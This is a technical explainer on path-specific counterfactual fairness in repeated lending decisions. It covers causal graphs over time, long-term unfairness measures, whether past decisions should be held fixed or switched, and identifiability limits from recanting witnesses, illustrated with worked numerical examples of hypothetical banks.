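# Path-specific fairness constraints in repeated decisions about the same people

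## Path-specific fairness and decisions that feed back

A path-specific fairness constraint forbids a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, from influencing a decision about a person along some causal paths and permits it along others. A regulator might, for instance, forbid a bank to treat women's loan applications differently from men's but let it consider income, even though sex affects income too. Researchers in machine learning first worked out such constraints for single decisions. But banks see many of the same applicants every year, and last year's decision affects this year's application. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, describe a typical case in which a borrower who defaults on a loan gets a lower credit score, which then counts against the next application. A discriminatory decision can also affect a person's credit record,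 and a bank that later considers only the record will still be acting on the effects of that discrimination.

A hypothetical bank has applicants from an advantaged group, s+, and a disadvantaged group, s−. S denotes the group and X denotes credit, which is good or poor. In the first year, 60% of s+ and 40% of s− have good credit. Loan officers decide who gets a loan, and they favour s+ at both credit levels. A loan helps the applicant's credit the following year, equally in both groups.

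| Credit this year | Chance of approval, s+ | Chance of approval, s− | Chance of good credit next year after a loan | Chance of good credit next year after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Overall, the officers approve 70% of s+ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 40% of s−. How much of that 30-point gap is unfair depends on what causes it, and the approval rates alone don't show the cause.

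### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out. For the bank's first year, one equation gives credit X as a function of S and noise, and another gives the decision Ŷ as a function of S, X and separate noise. The causal graph represents this model with the arrows S → X, S → Ŷ and X → Ŷ. Credit is a mediator because part of S's influence on the decision passes through it. The example also assumes that the noise terms are independent, so no hidden factor affects both credit and the decision.

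A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting S to s− for everyone is a hard intervention. It mimics a randomised experiment, but an imaginary one, because nobody can run a trial that assigns people their race or gender, as Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) point out in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*.

A soft intervention replaces the equation with another equation. Hu and Zhang treat the deployment of a classifier as a soft intervention. The classifier's rule for producing Ŷ replaces the officers' rule, which shifts everything downstream of the decision, including next year's credit. Measuring how fair a new classifier would be therefore requires a soft intervention on the decision and a hard one on S at the same time.

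Counterfactuals concern people whose facts are already known, such as whether a particular applicant in s− with poor credit would have got the loan as a member of s+. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard three steps for answering such a question. The first step, abduction, is to work out from the applicant's record which noise values are likely. The second, action, is to set S to s+. The third, prediction, is to run the equations forward with the same noise, which carries over whatever is particular to the person.

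### Different values of S along different arrows

Setting S to s+ everywhere changes the decision through every route at once. Isolating one route requires S to take one value along some arrows and another value along the rest. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) showed how to define this. It started from a US appeals court's test for employment discrimination, which asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" must mean the qualifications the person actually has, not those that a person of the other race would typically have.

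Suppose that the direct arrow S → Ŷ is unfair and that the route through credit is fair. With s− as the baseline, the calculation runs backwards from the decision:

1. Two arrows enter Ŷ, one from S and one from X.
2. The arrow from S is unfair, so it carries the switched value, s+.
3. The arrow from X lies on the fair route, so it carries the credit that the applicant would have under the baseline. Write this as X(s−).
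4. The decision then becomes Ŷ(s+, X(s−)): what the officers would decide if they saw a member of s+ who had the credit of a member of s−.

This is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical value sits inside another. Its approval rate in the example is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. The baseline rate is 0.40, so the path-specific effect along the direct arrow is 20 percentage points. If the credit route were the unfair one, the relevant quantity would be Ŷ(s−, X(s+)), with a rate of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 and an effect of 10 percentage points.

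The two effects add up to the full 30 points only because the officers favour s+ by the same margin at both credit levels, and in general they need not add up to the total. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect of a switch minus the indirect effect of the reverse switch, which is a simple sum when the equations are linear.

For larger graphs Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, give the same procedure as a recursive rule. A fair arrow passes on the value its source would have under the baseline. An unfair arrow passes on a value that one works out by applying the rule again, one step further back. (Whether data suffice to compute the result is a separate matter, and in some graphs they do not.)

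They also distinguish an arrow that is unfair in itself from one that only transmits unfairness, which becomes important once decisions repeat. If the arrow S → X is unfair, then X → Ŷ transmits that unfairness, even though there is nothing wrong with using credit to decide on loans.

### The constraint for a single decision

Chiappa and Gillam call a decision path-specifically counterfactually fair toward an individual if it matches the decision the person would have received had the sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Their motivating case is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, where women had a lower overall admission rate, largely because more of them applied to the most selective departments. Counterfactual fairness, the earlier requirement of Kusner and colleagues, applies to every path, fair or unfair, so it would treat the influence of sex through choice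 of department as a violation, though Chiappa and Gillam hold that this influence is not unfair.

People disagree about whether the Berkeley outcome was fair. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that outside influences affected applicants' choice of department, and that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of the socialisation behind those choices. Calculation can't resolve this disagreement, because the definition takes the list of unfair paths as an input. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes drawing up the list as a decision for institutions.

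Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, turned the idea into a general formula. Let π be the set of unfair paths and o the observed facts on which one conditions. The path-specific counterfactual effect of switching S from s₀ to s₁ is

PCE_π(s₁, s₀ | o) = P(Ŷ = 1 with s₁ along π and s₀ along all other paths | o) − P(Ŷ = 1 with s₀ along all paths | o).

A predictor satisfies PC fairness if this effect is zero, and τ-PC fairness if its absolute value is at most τ. The effect depends on which paths are in π and which facts about the person are given. If π contains all paths and the facts are the person's group and features, PC fairness reduces to counterfactual fairness. If π contains only the direct arrow and no facts are given, the effect measures direct discrimination in the whole population.

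Suppose the bank replaces its officers with a classifier that ignores S and approves 70% of applicants with good credit and 20% of those with poor credit. If only the direct arrow is unfair, the classifier satisfies the constraint exactly. It does not satisfy counterfactual fairness, because S still affects the decision through credit. First-year approval rates would be 50% for s+ and 40% for s−.

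### Group averages and individual applicants

The choice of facts to condition on matters because a constraint that conditions on none applies to an average, in which opposite wrongs can cancel out. Suppose the bank treats s− as in the table but approves every member of s+ with good credit and none with poor credit. The average effect along the direct arrow is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.40 = 0. Yet a member of s− with good credit would have had a 30-point better chance if the bank had seen them as a member of s+, and one with poor credit a 20-point worse chance. Conditioning on S and X exposes both effects. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020), one of several attempts to enforce fairness at this level, trains a classifier while forcing an upper bound on individual unfairness close to zero.

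The word "individual" is slightly inaccurate here, because the condition averages over unrecorded differences among people with the same recorded group and features. It still requires more of the causal model than a group average does. Loftus and colleagues explain that models which agree on the result of every possible experiment can still disagree about what would have happened to a given person.

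In the bank example, two models can differ by 13 percentage points on the same applicant's counterfactual chance of approval. Suppose that the credit route also counts as unfair, and take an applicant from s− with poor credit, whose actual chance of approval by the loan officers is 20%. In one model, a single noise value ranks all applicants, and credit is good for the lowest 60% of values in s+ and the lowest 40% in s−. A third of the poor-credit members of s− would then have had good credit as members of s+, so the applicant's counterfactual chance is 57%. In another model, independent noise values determine a person's credit under s+ and under s−. The applicant's actual credit then gives no information about their counterfactual credit, and the chance is 70%. Both models reproduce the same data and group averages, and no experiment could tell them apart.

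### Why fairness in one round does not last

The discussion so far stops at the decision itself. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how the decision affects people afterwards. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) describes it as some of the earliest technical work on the question. The model covers a single step. A bank sees each applicant's credit score, which determines the probability of repayment, and chooses whom to lend to in each of two groups. Repayment raises the score and default lowers it. Rejected applicants' scores stay the same on average. Liu, Dean and colleagues study the change in the disadvantaged group's mean score.

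They compared a bank that only maximises profit with one that must also meet a fairness criterion. The criterion was either demographic parity, which requires equal lending rates in both groups, or equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among those in each group who would repay.

In their simulation, a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. Without a fairness criterion, a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment lends only when that chance exceeds 80%, so it never lowers either group's mean score. A fairness criterion can push the bank to lend to people with lower scores in the disadvantaged group, and past some lending rate, defaults lower the group's mean score more than repayments raise it.

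Liu and colleagues worked out when this happens. Suppose that the disadvantaged group's mean score would fall if the bank lent to it at the rate it would freely choose for the other group. Demographic parity then lowers the mean whenever the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population, because overlending to a small group costs the bank less than cutting back on lending to a large, profitable one. Equal opportunity has the same effect under a parallel condition that uses lending rates among eventual repayers instead of overall rates. Equal opportunity can also give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than the profit-maximising bank would, so neither criterion is safer in every population.

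In a simulation using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers at the four-to-one loss ratio, but equal opportunity did not. At ten to one, the bank was so cautious that neither constraint lowered it. The simulation assumes score changes of 75 and 150 points, so it shows that the harm is possible with realistic score distributions, not that any actual lender caused it.

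These results are also about lending rates. The model does not represent how group membership causally affects credit, so it has no fair or unfair paths. But the difficulty is general, because a constraint on today's decisions does not restrict how those decisions affect tomorrow's applicants. Later work found it in other forms. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions whose use changes the data they are later applied to, cites findings that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once deployed.

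A path-specific constraint has the same problem, as the invented bank's second year shows. The loan officers decide in the first year, and the classifier that ignores S decides in the second. By then 66% of s+ and 48% of s− have good credit, and the classifier approves 53% of s+ and 44% of s−. Within the second year there is no direct arrow from S to the decision, and the constraint holds exactly. But if the officers had treated s− in the first year as they treated s+, 56% of s− would now have good credit and the classifier would approve 48% of the group. Four of the nine percentage points between the groups' approval rates therefore come from the first year's discrimination, which affects the second year's decisions through the credit record, the path that the constraint permits.

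## Choosing the unfair paths when one round leads to the next

In the invented bank's second year, discrimination from the first year affected applicants through their credit records, a path the constraint permitted. A constraint for several years needs a causal graph that covers all of them, and someone has to decide again which paths in that graph are unfair.

### The causal graph over time

The graph repeats the variables once per round, where a round is one decision and its consequences. Xₜ stands for an applicant's credit in round t and Yₜ for the decision in that round. S appears only once because it does not change. Hu and Zhang draw these arrows:

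- S → X₁. The groups differ in credit before the bank's first decision.
- S → Yₜ. The bank may use group membership itself in any round.
- Xₜ → Yₜ. The bank considers current credit.
- Xₜ → Xₜ₊₁ and Yₜ → Xₜ₊₁. Credit in the next round depends on present credit and on the decision.

In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019), Creager, Madras and colleagues proposed causal graphs as a common language for research on fairness in changing systems. Earlier papers had each used their own model of lending, hiring or recommendation. Creager and colleagues redrew several of these as structural causal models, including Liu and colleagues' one-step lending model, and treated a new lending policy as a soft intervention on the decision.

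An example from Creager and colleagues shows how much the arrows from decisions to later features matter. Two groups start with different average scores, and the policy treats everyone above a threshold. Treatment raises a person's score and refusal lowers it. One group's average can then keep rising while the other's keeps falling, even though the policy does not use group membership. Creager and colleagues offered the graphs as a tool for analysis and did not endorse any particular fairness constraint.

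Two paths lead from S to the first decision, four lead to the second, and the count doubles with each further round, reaching 1,024 at the tenth. That is too many to judge one at a time, so definitions of long-term fairness use a rule to classify the paths as fair or unfair. They differ in which rule they use.

### Features that the decisions reshape

Hu and Zhang call a feature irrelevant if a bank can justifiably use it and if it changes only by itself or through outside forces. Every other feature is relevant, either because its use may be unjustifiable or because the decisions change it over time. The names are confusing, since a bank may rely heavily on an "irrelevant" feature. Any influence of S that reaches a later decision through relevant features alone counts as discriminatory, and influence through irrelevant features counts as explainable.

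Wages from an employer with no connection to the bank might be an irrelevant feature. Credit is a relevant feature, even if it is reasonable to consider, because loans and refusals change it. The path through credit, which was fair for a single decision, therefore becomes unfair once the bank decides repeatedly. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) had already measured direct and indirect discrimination in single decisions as path-specific effects, and left it to the law to determine how large an effect counts as discrimination.

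Hu and Zhang use the sorted features to define two quantities. The first, long-term unfairness, concerns the decision at the horizon T, the last round that the constraint covers. Let π be the set of paths that leave S through X₁ and reach Y_T through relevant features and decisions only. Long-term unfairness is the probability of approval at round T with s+ along π minus the probability with s− along π. The new classifier makes all the decisions in both cases.

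Per-round unfairness is the effect of S on Yₜ within round t. It includes the direct arrow S → Yₜ and any path through a redlining feature, one that a bank cannot justifiably use, such as a postcode that stands in for race.

Hu and Zhang impose limits on both quantities. A per-round limit does not address gaps that already exist between the groups. A long-term limit alone would let the bank discriminate in any single round as long as the result at the horizon met the limit, even though laws such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act apply to each lending decision.

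### Where s+ and s− enter the formula

If there are no irrelevant or redlining features, the approval probability at the horizon with s+ along π is a sum of products:

P(Y_T = 1) = Σ P(x₁ | s+) · P(y₁ | x₁, s−) · P(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · P(y₂ | x₂, s−) · … · P(x_T | x_T₋₁, y_T₋₁) · P(Y_T = 1 | x_T, s−)

Each product is the probability that one sequence of credit levels and earlier decisions occurs and ends in approval, and the sum runs over all such sequences. The value s+ appears only in the first factor, because π leaves S only through X₁. Later credit depends on s+ indirectly, through x₁. The decision factors all contain s−, because the direct arrows S → Yₜ are not in π and so keep the baseline value. Replacing s+ with s− in the first factor gives the probability to subtract.

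The formula does not quite match Hu and Zhang's reason for it. They regard an effect as discriminatory if it is "due to biased decisions made by the decision making system in the past". Yet the formula leaves out the path S → Y₁ → X₂ → Y₂ because that path does not pass through X₁. Along this path, a bank treats a group worse in round 1, which damages the group's credit and so affects the decision in round 2. This is how the loan officers' discrimination persisted into the second year. The per-round limit restricts the discrimination in round 1 but does not measure its later effects. The omission matters if the limit allows the bank some unfairness in each round, but not if per-round unfairness is exactly zero throughout.

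The formula also covers more than the stated reason does. It includes the whole effect of S on X₁, which arose before the bank made any decision, so the constraint requires the bank to make up for a gap it may not have helped create.

### Two rounds of lending

A second bank uses the same classifier in every round. The classifier never sees S. It approves 80% of applicants with good credit (X = 1) and 20% of those with poor credit (X = 0). In round 1, 70% of s+ and 50% of s− have good credit. The chance of good credit in round 2 is the same for both groups:

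| Credit in round 1 | Chance of good credit in round 2 after approval | Chance of good credit in round 2 after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In round 1, the classifier approves 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 of s+ and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 of s−, a gap of 0.12.

To find the gap in round 2, we first average over the round 1 decision. The probability of having good credit in round 2 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 for someone who had good credit in round 1, and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26 for someone who had poor credit. The share with good credit in round 2 is therefore 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.68 in s+ and 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.56 in s−. The classifier approves 0.608 of s+ and 0.536 of s−, so the gap is 0.072.

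Per-round unfairness is zero in both rounds because the classifier ignores S. Long-term unfairness with the horizon at round 2 is the full 0.072, because all of it starts with the difference in first-round credit.

Good credit in one round raises the chance of good credit in the next from 0.26 to 0.86, so the credit gap shrinks to 0.6 times its size each round. A gap of 0.20 becomes 0.12, then 0.072, and the approval gap shrinks by the same factor. The share with good credit approaches 65% in both groups.

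The classifier affects how quickly the gap shrinks. If the bank approved everyone, the factor would be 0.4. If it approved everyone with good credit and nobody with poor credit, the factor would be 0.7. The rule that follows credit most closely therefore preserves the inherited gap longest. With two credit levels and identical transitions for both groups, the gap can never grow, because the factor is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The gap can grow when credit is measured on a finer scale, as the threshold example of Creager and colleagues shows.

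### When group membership affects the transition as well

Inherited gaps fade in this example because S has no further influence after round 1. Many models do not make that assumption. Creager and colleagues let S affect every transition from one round's features to the next, and *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (Hu, Wu and Zhang, 2024) includes an arrow from S to the features in every round.

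Suppose the chance of good credit in the next round is 0.05 lower for members of s− than for members of s+ with the same credit and the same decision, perhaps because other lenders charge members of s− more. The bank and its classifier stay the same. Each round now multiplies the credit gap by 0.6 and then adds 0.05.

| Round | Approval gap, same transitions | Approval gap, transitions 0.05 worse for s− |
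|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.075 |

The approval gap settles at 0.075 however long the bank waits. It would reach the same level if the groups had started with equal credit.

Hu and Zhang's product formula would miss part of this because S does not appear in its transition factors. With s+ in only the first factor, the formula still gives 0.072 for round 2, but the actual gap is 0.102. To count the rest, every credit factor must also use s+. Hu and Zhang needed to do this for their simulated loan data, because the rule that generates the data adds 1.0 to one group's financial status in each round and only 0.2 to the other's, a difference that has no arrow in their graph.

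Adding the arrow also means deciding whether to count it as unfair. The bank does not control other lenders' behavior, which is a reason to treat their effect as explainable. But that effect comes through credit, which the bank's decisions also change, and the sorting of features makes all of credit relevant. The rule cannot separate the part of credit that the bank caused from the part that other lenders caused.

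Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, instead divide inequality by mechanism into inequality inherited from the past, inequality that comes from decisions, and inequality that comes from the dynamics of the environment. They define the dynamics as fair if no arrow runs directly from the sensitive attribute to the next state or to the reward, which is the benefit a person receives in that round. The second bank's transitions meet this definition in their original form but not in their altered form.

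Deng and colleagues conclude from this result that if the dynamics are unfair, equal long-term outcomes require a policy that treats the disadvantaged group better than others in the same state. If the dynamics are fair, a policy should minimize such differences in treatment, since they could themselves widen the gap.

### Whether past decisions change along with S

The definitions differ most in how they treat the bank's past decisions about the applicant. Suppose the bank refused a member of s− a loan in round 1, and we ask how it would treat that person in round 2 if they had been a member of s+. As a member of s+, they might have got the round 1 loan. The hypothetical can include that loan or keep the actual refusal.

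*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from data a policy that maximises reward over many rounds. A policy gives the probability of each decision for a person in a given state. The paper's definition requires that these probabilities would be the same for a person with a given history if their sensitive attribute were different "while experiencing the same action sequence". *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and specifies that it holds all past actions and all the noise constant.

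For example, two applicants might have good credit in round 1. The loan officer approves the member of s+ and refuses the member of s− because of their groups. The approved applicant then has a 0.9 chance of good credit in round 2, and the refused one has a 0.7 chance. The second bank's classifier approves them with probabilities 0.74 and 0.62. If the hypothetical changes the officer's decision along with S, the second applicant's chance of approval in round 2 is 12 percentage points higher than it was after the refusal. If the hypothetical keeps the refusal, and S has no other effect on credit, the applicant's credit would have been the same in either group, so the measured unfairness is zero.

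The choice also matters when the officer ignores group membership. Suppose a member of s− had poor credit in round 1, was refused, and has poor credit again in round 2. The classifier approves this applicant with probability 0.20. The counterfactual calculation assumes that a single noise value ranks people in each equation, as in one of the two models for individual applicants above.

1. The applicant belongs to the half of s− with poor credit. Two fifths of that half would have had good credit as members of s+.
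2. With the refusal held fixed, those who would have had good credit in round 1 would have it in round 2 with probability (0.7 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.625. The overall chance of good credit is 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25, and the chance of approval is 0.35.
3. With the decision free to change, three quarters of those with better first-round credit would also have got the loan. Their chance of good credit in round 2 rises to 0.8125. The overall chance becomes 0.325, and the chance of approval is 0.395.

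So Wang and colleagues' definition still detects 15 of the 19.5 points of unfairness here, because S affects credit directly as well as through the loan. It leaves out the 4.5 points that depend on the first decision.

In Hu and Zhang's graph, the definitions cover different paths to the second decision:

| Path | Per-round, Hu and Zhang | Long-term, Hu and Zhang | Past decisions fixed, Wang and colleagues | Past decisions switched, all paths |
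|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → Y₂ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| S → X₁ → X₂ → Y₂ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S → X₁ → Y₁ → X₂ → Y₂ | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| S → Y₁ → X₂ → Y₂ | No | No | No | Yes |

### The case for holding past decisions fixed

One argument for holding earlier decisions fixed concerns responsibility. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, discuss a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people the police have arrested. The arrests may have been discriminatory. The test for whether the prosecutor discriminates takes the arrests as given and compares the charging decisions when the prosecutor perceives the arrested people as Black with those when the prosecutor perceives them as white. Gaebler and colleagues say that this quantity closely matches the legal idea of disparate treatment.

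The effect with the arrest held fixed is also easier to measure, because it requires only the files of arrested people, provided that those files contain everything that influences the prosecutor's decision. Police may keep no record of the people they decided not to arrest, so data on a changed first decision may not exist. This measure also holds the arrest report and the criminal record fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues let a person's other features change with S.

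But holding past actions fixed can allow an unfair rule to pass as fair. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy may take the list of past actions as an input and still satisfy their definition, because the list is the same in the real and the hypothetical history. A bank could therefore approve exactly the applicants it approved last time. If its officers refused people last time because of their group, the new rule repeats all of those refusals and still counts as counterfactually fair.

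### The case for switching them

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) argue in *Systemic Discrimination* that comparing people with the same record overlooks discrimination that produced the record. Their legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule was the same for Black and white employees, but discrimination in schooling had left fewer Black employees with diplomas, and the diploma had no bearing on the ability to do the jobs. The court found the rule discriminatory.

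They also ran an experiment that compares the two choices directly. Real hiring managers rated three sets of CVs for entry-level jobs:

- Set A had distinctively white names and the work experience that white applicants typically obtain.
- Set B had distinctively Black names and the same distribution of work experience as set A.
- Set C had distinctively Black names and the thinner work experience that Black applicants obtain after discrimination in earlier hiring, at rates taken from a previous field study.

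The difference between A and B, which measures discrimination with the earlier hiring decisions held fixed, was small and statistically insignificant. The difference between A and C, which lets the earlier decisions change with race, was about 20% of a standard deviation. The managers knew about the earlier discrimination and how it had affected the CVs, yet they did not correct for it. The published version of the work, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), reports a field experiment in which racial discrimination accumulates over several rounds of hiring.

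Switching past decisions requires choosing how far back to start. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the total effect of race on arrest and charging is "total" only if the process starts at the arrest. If it starts when an officer decides whom to stop, the same number is the effect of race on the later stages, with the stop held fixed. One could go back further, to which streets the police patrol or how a person's parents were treated, and there is no natural starting point. The loan graph puts everything before round 1 into the single arrow S → X₁, so switching past decisions there means switching those made since round 1.

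The two choices agree if every earlier decision was fair in the sense of Wang and colleagues. Changing S would not have changed those decisions, so it makes no difference whether the hypothetical holds them fixed. The choice matters when a new policy replaces an unfair one, or when another institution made the earlier decisions. It also matters somewhat for learned policies, because they satisfy the definition only approximately. Small violations in one round can affect credit in the next, and a measure that holds past decisions fixed will not detect that effect.

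When a bank replaces discriminatory loan officers with a classifier, the choice of unfair paths depends on the purpose of the constraint. The officers' past decisions can stay fixed if the purpose is to establish whether the classifier treats people differently because of their group, but they have to change along with S if it is to stop the officers' discrimination from continuing to harm applicants.

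Gaebler and colleagues add that holding the past fixed is often harder to make sense of when one person makes both decisions. A prosecutor can receive a file that lists a different race, but when one police officer handles an entire encounter that ends in the use of force, it is hard to imagine the officer's perception of race changing partway through. Such a change is easier to imagine in some cases, such as when the name on a driver's license alters an officer's first impression of a motorist. A classifier is like the prosecutor because anyone can change the recorded value of S before round 2 and run the classifier again.

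### What a horizon leaves out

Hu and Zhang's long-term constraint applies only to the decision at the horizon and doesn't limit later rounds. In the version of the example with worse transitions for s−, if some earlier policy has given the groups equal credit by the horizon, the approval gap there is zero and the bank meets the constraint exactly. If the bank then uses the usual classifier from that point on, the gap is 0.030 after one round and 0.048 after two, and it climbs back towards 0.075.

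If the groups have identical transitions, equal credit at the horizon lasts, because the groups no longer differ. On a finer credit scale, equal approval rates would not guarantee lasting equality. One group might consist of middling applicants and the other of a mixture of excellent and poor ones, so the groups could have the same approval rate this year and different rates next year.

Hu and colleagues compare the groups' features at the horizon instead of the decisions, using the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average change in people's features that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. With two credit levels, it is the difference in the share with good credit, which is 0.12 in round 2 of the original example. They prove that for any classifier that ignores S, the approval gap is at most this distance times the classifier's steepness, meaning how fast the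 approval probability can change with credit. The second bank's classifier has steepness 0.6, so the bound is 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072, which equals its approval gap. The measure counts every path from S to the features, so past decisions change along with S, but it too applies to one chosen round.

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) let S affect any part of the process and define a gain for each move from one state of qualification to the next. A policy is fair if the expected total gain is the same under s+ and s−. They also separate the part of the difference that the policy causes immediately from the part it causes later through the environment. However, they require gains to be additive, so the sum over all rounds equals the gain from the first state to the last. Losses in some rounds can therefore be offset by gains in others, and a policy can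 meet the constraint without being fair in the rounds in between.

Equal gains can also preserve an old gap. If good credit became 10 points more common in both groups, the original 20-point difference would remain. Between the first two rounds of the original example, the share with good credit falls by 2 points in s+ and rises by 6 in s−. If the average for each group starts from that group's own credit, the criterion counts this as an 8-point disparity in gains, even though the gap between the groups is narrowing.

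## When the effect along the chosen paths can be computed from data

A bank can compute Hu and Zhang's product formula because its records contain every factor, such as the share of s+ with good credit. Other choices of unfair paths lead to a formula with a factor that no record can supply. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in every causal model that has the same graph and fits the same data. A path-specific effect can be unidentifiable even if the bank has unlimited data and the graph has no hidden variables.

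### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, described a kite-shaped graph pattern that prevents the effect along the chosen paths from being computed from data. A variable is a recanting witness if an unfair path and a fair path are the same up to that variable and then separate. The effect depends on the value the variable would have under s+ for the unfair path and under s− for the fair path. The name refers to a witness who takes back earlier testimony, because the variable is given a different value for each path.

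Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness for the effect of AZT on survival through antibiotics. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so the effect of AZT on survival through painkillers is identifiable.

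Avin and colleagues proved that even the results of every possible experiment don't determine the effect if there is a witness. Those results do determine it if there is no witness and no hidden common cause. The proof compares two models of a binary cause Z and a binary variable R. Switching Z changes R for everybody in one model and for one person in three in the other. In both models, R is 1 for two thirds of people when Z is 0 and for one third when Z is 1. An experiment shows each person under only one value of Z, so it can't distinguish the models.

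### Which paths in the loan graph have a witness

Suppose a regulator holds the second bank responsible for the effects of its past decisions but not for the tendency of credit to persist on its own. The path S → X₁ → Y₁ → X₂ → Y₂ is unfair, and S → X₁ → X₂ → Y₂ is fair. The paths split at X₁, which makes X₁ a recanting witness. Computing the unfair effect would require knowing each person's first-round credit both as a member of s+ and of s−.

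*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the condition as a requirement that each arrow out of S carry a single value, which is easier to apply. The regulator's version fails the condition because S → X₁ would have to carry both s+ and s−. The lasting effect of the first bank's loan officers meets it because their discrimination enters through S → Y₁. That arrow can carry s+ while S → X₁ carries s−, which made it possible to attribute four of the nine points in the second-year gap to the officers.

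Hu and Zhang's long-term effect also meets the condition if there are no irrelevant features, because every path through X₁ is then unfair and S → X₁ carries only s+. But sorting paths by feature does not always avoid the problem. Suppose the bank may use wages but not postcodes, and a person's neighbourhood affects which jobs they can reach. Postcode is then a witness, because the path from it directly to the decision is unfair and the path from it through wages is fair. An arrow from wages to credit would not cause this problem, because every path through wages is fair. Hu and Zhang acknowledge that a kite would prevent an accurate estimate of long-term unfairness and leave that case to future work.

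Definitions that hold past decisions fixed have the same difficulty, because they switch first-round credit but not the decision that followed from it. Algorithms that use these definitions therefore need another assumption, usually about how a person's noise carries over from one group to the other.

### The range for the second bank

In the bank's records, 70% of s+ and 50% of s− have good credit in round 1. The records don't show the share q of people who would have good credit under both values of S. This share can't exceed 0.5, the smaller of the two observed shares. It also can't be below 0.2, because 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2 and so must overlap by at least 0.2.

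With s− as the baseline, the effect of the unfair path follows in three steps:

1. The bank makes its first decision as if it saw the credit that the person would have as a member of s+. This raises the chance of a loan by 0.6 for someone who would have good credit only as a member of s+, and lowers it by 0.6 for someone who would have it only as a member of s−.
2. The person's own credit stays at its s− value, because its direct effect on later credit is fair. A loan raises the chance of good credit in round 2 by 0.3 for people with poor credit and by 0.2 for people with good credit. The chance therefore rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the first type of person and falls by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the second.
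3. Good credit raises the chance of approval in round 2 by 0.6, so the changes in that chance are +0.108 and −0.072.

| First-round credit | Share if q = 0.5 | Share if q = 0.2 | Change in chance of approval in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good under both values of S | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Good only under s+ | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.108 |
| Good only under s− | 0 | 0.3 | −0.072 |
| Poor under both values of S | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

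The average change is 0.108 × (0.7 − q) − 0.072 × (0.5 − q) = 0.0396 − 0.036q, which is 0.0216 when q is 0.5 and 0.0324 when q is 0.2. Between 30% and 45% of the 0.072 approval gap therefore runs through the first decision, and more data on these variables cannot narrow this range. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2015) gives the general version of this calculation for a binary witness.

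### Assumptions that pick a single value

A common assumption is monotonicity, that being in s+ never lowers anyone's credit. Nobody then has good credit only under s−, so q is 0.5 and the effect is 0.0216, which is the lower end of the range and the value most favourable to the bank. A lower share of good credit in s+ would contradict the assumption, but the records can't confirm it. It would be false, for example, if lenders refused someone a credit card as a member of s−, but as a member of s+ that person would have got the card and missed payments on it.

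If a person's credit under one value of S were independent of their credit under the other, q would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the effect would be 0.027. Miles and colleagues consider this kind of independence unlikely in biology. It is also hard to believe for credit, since habits that help a person keep good credit in one group would probably help in the other.

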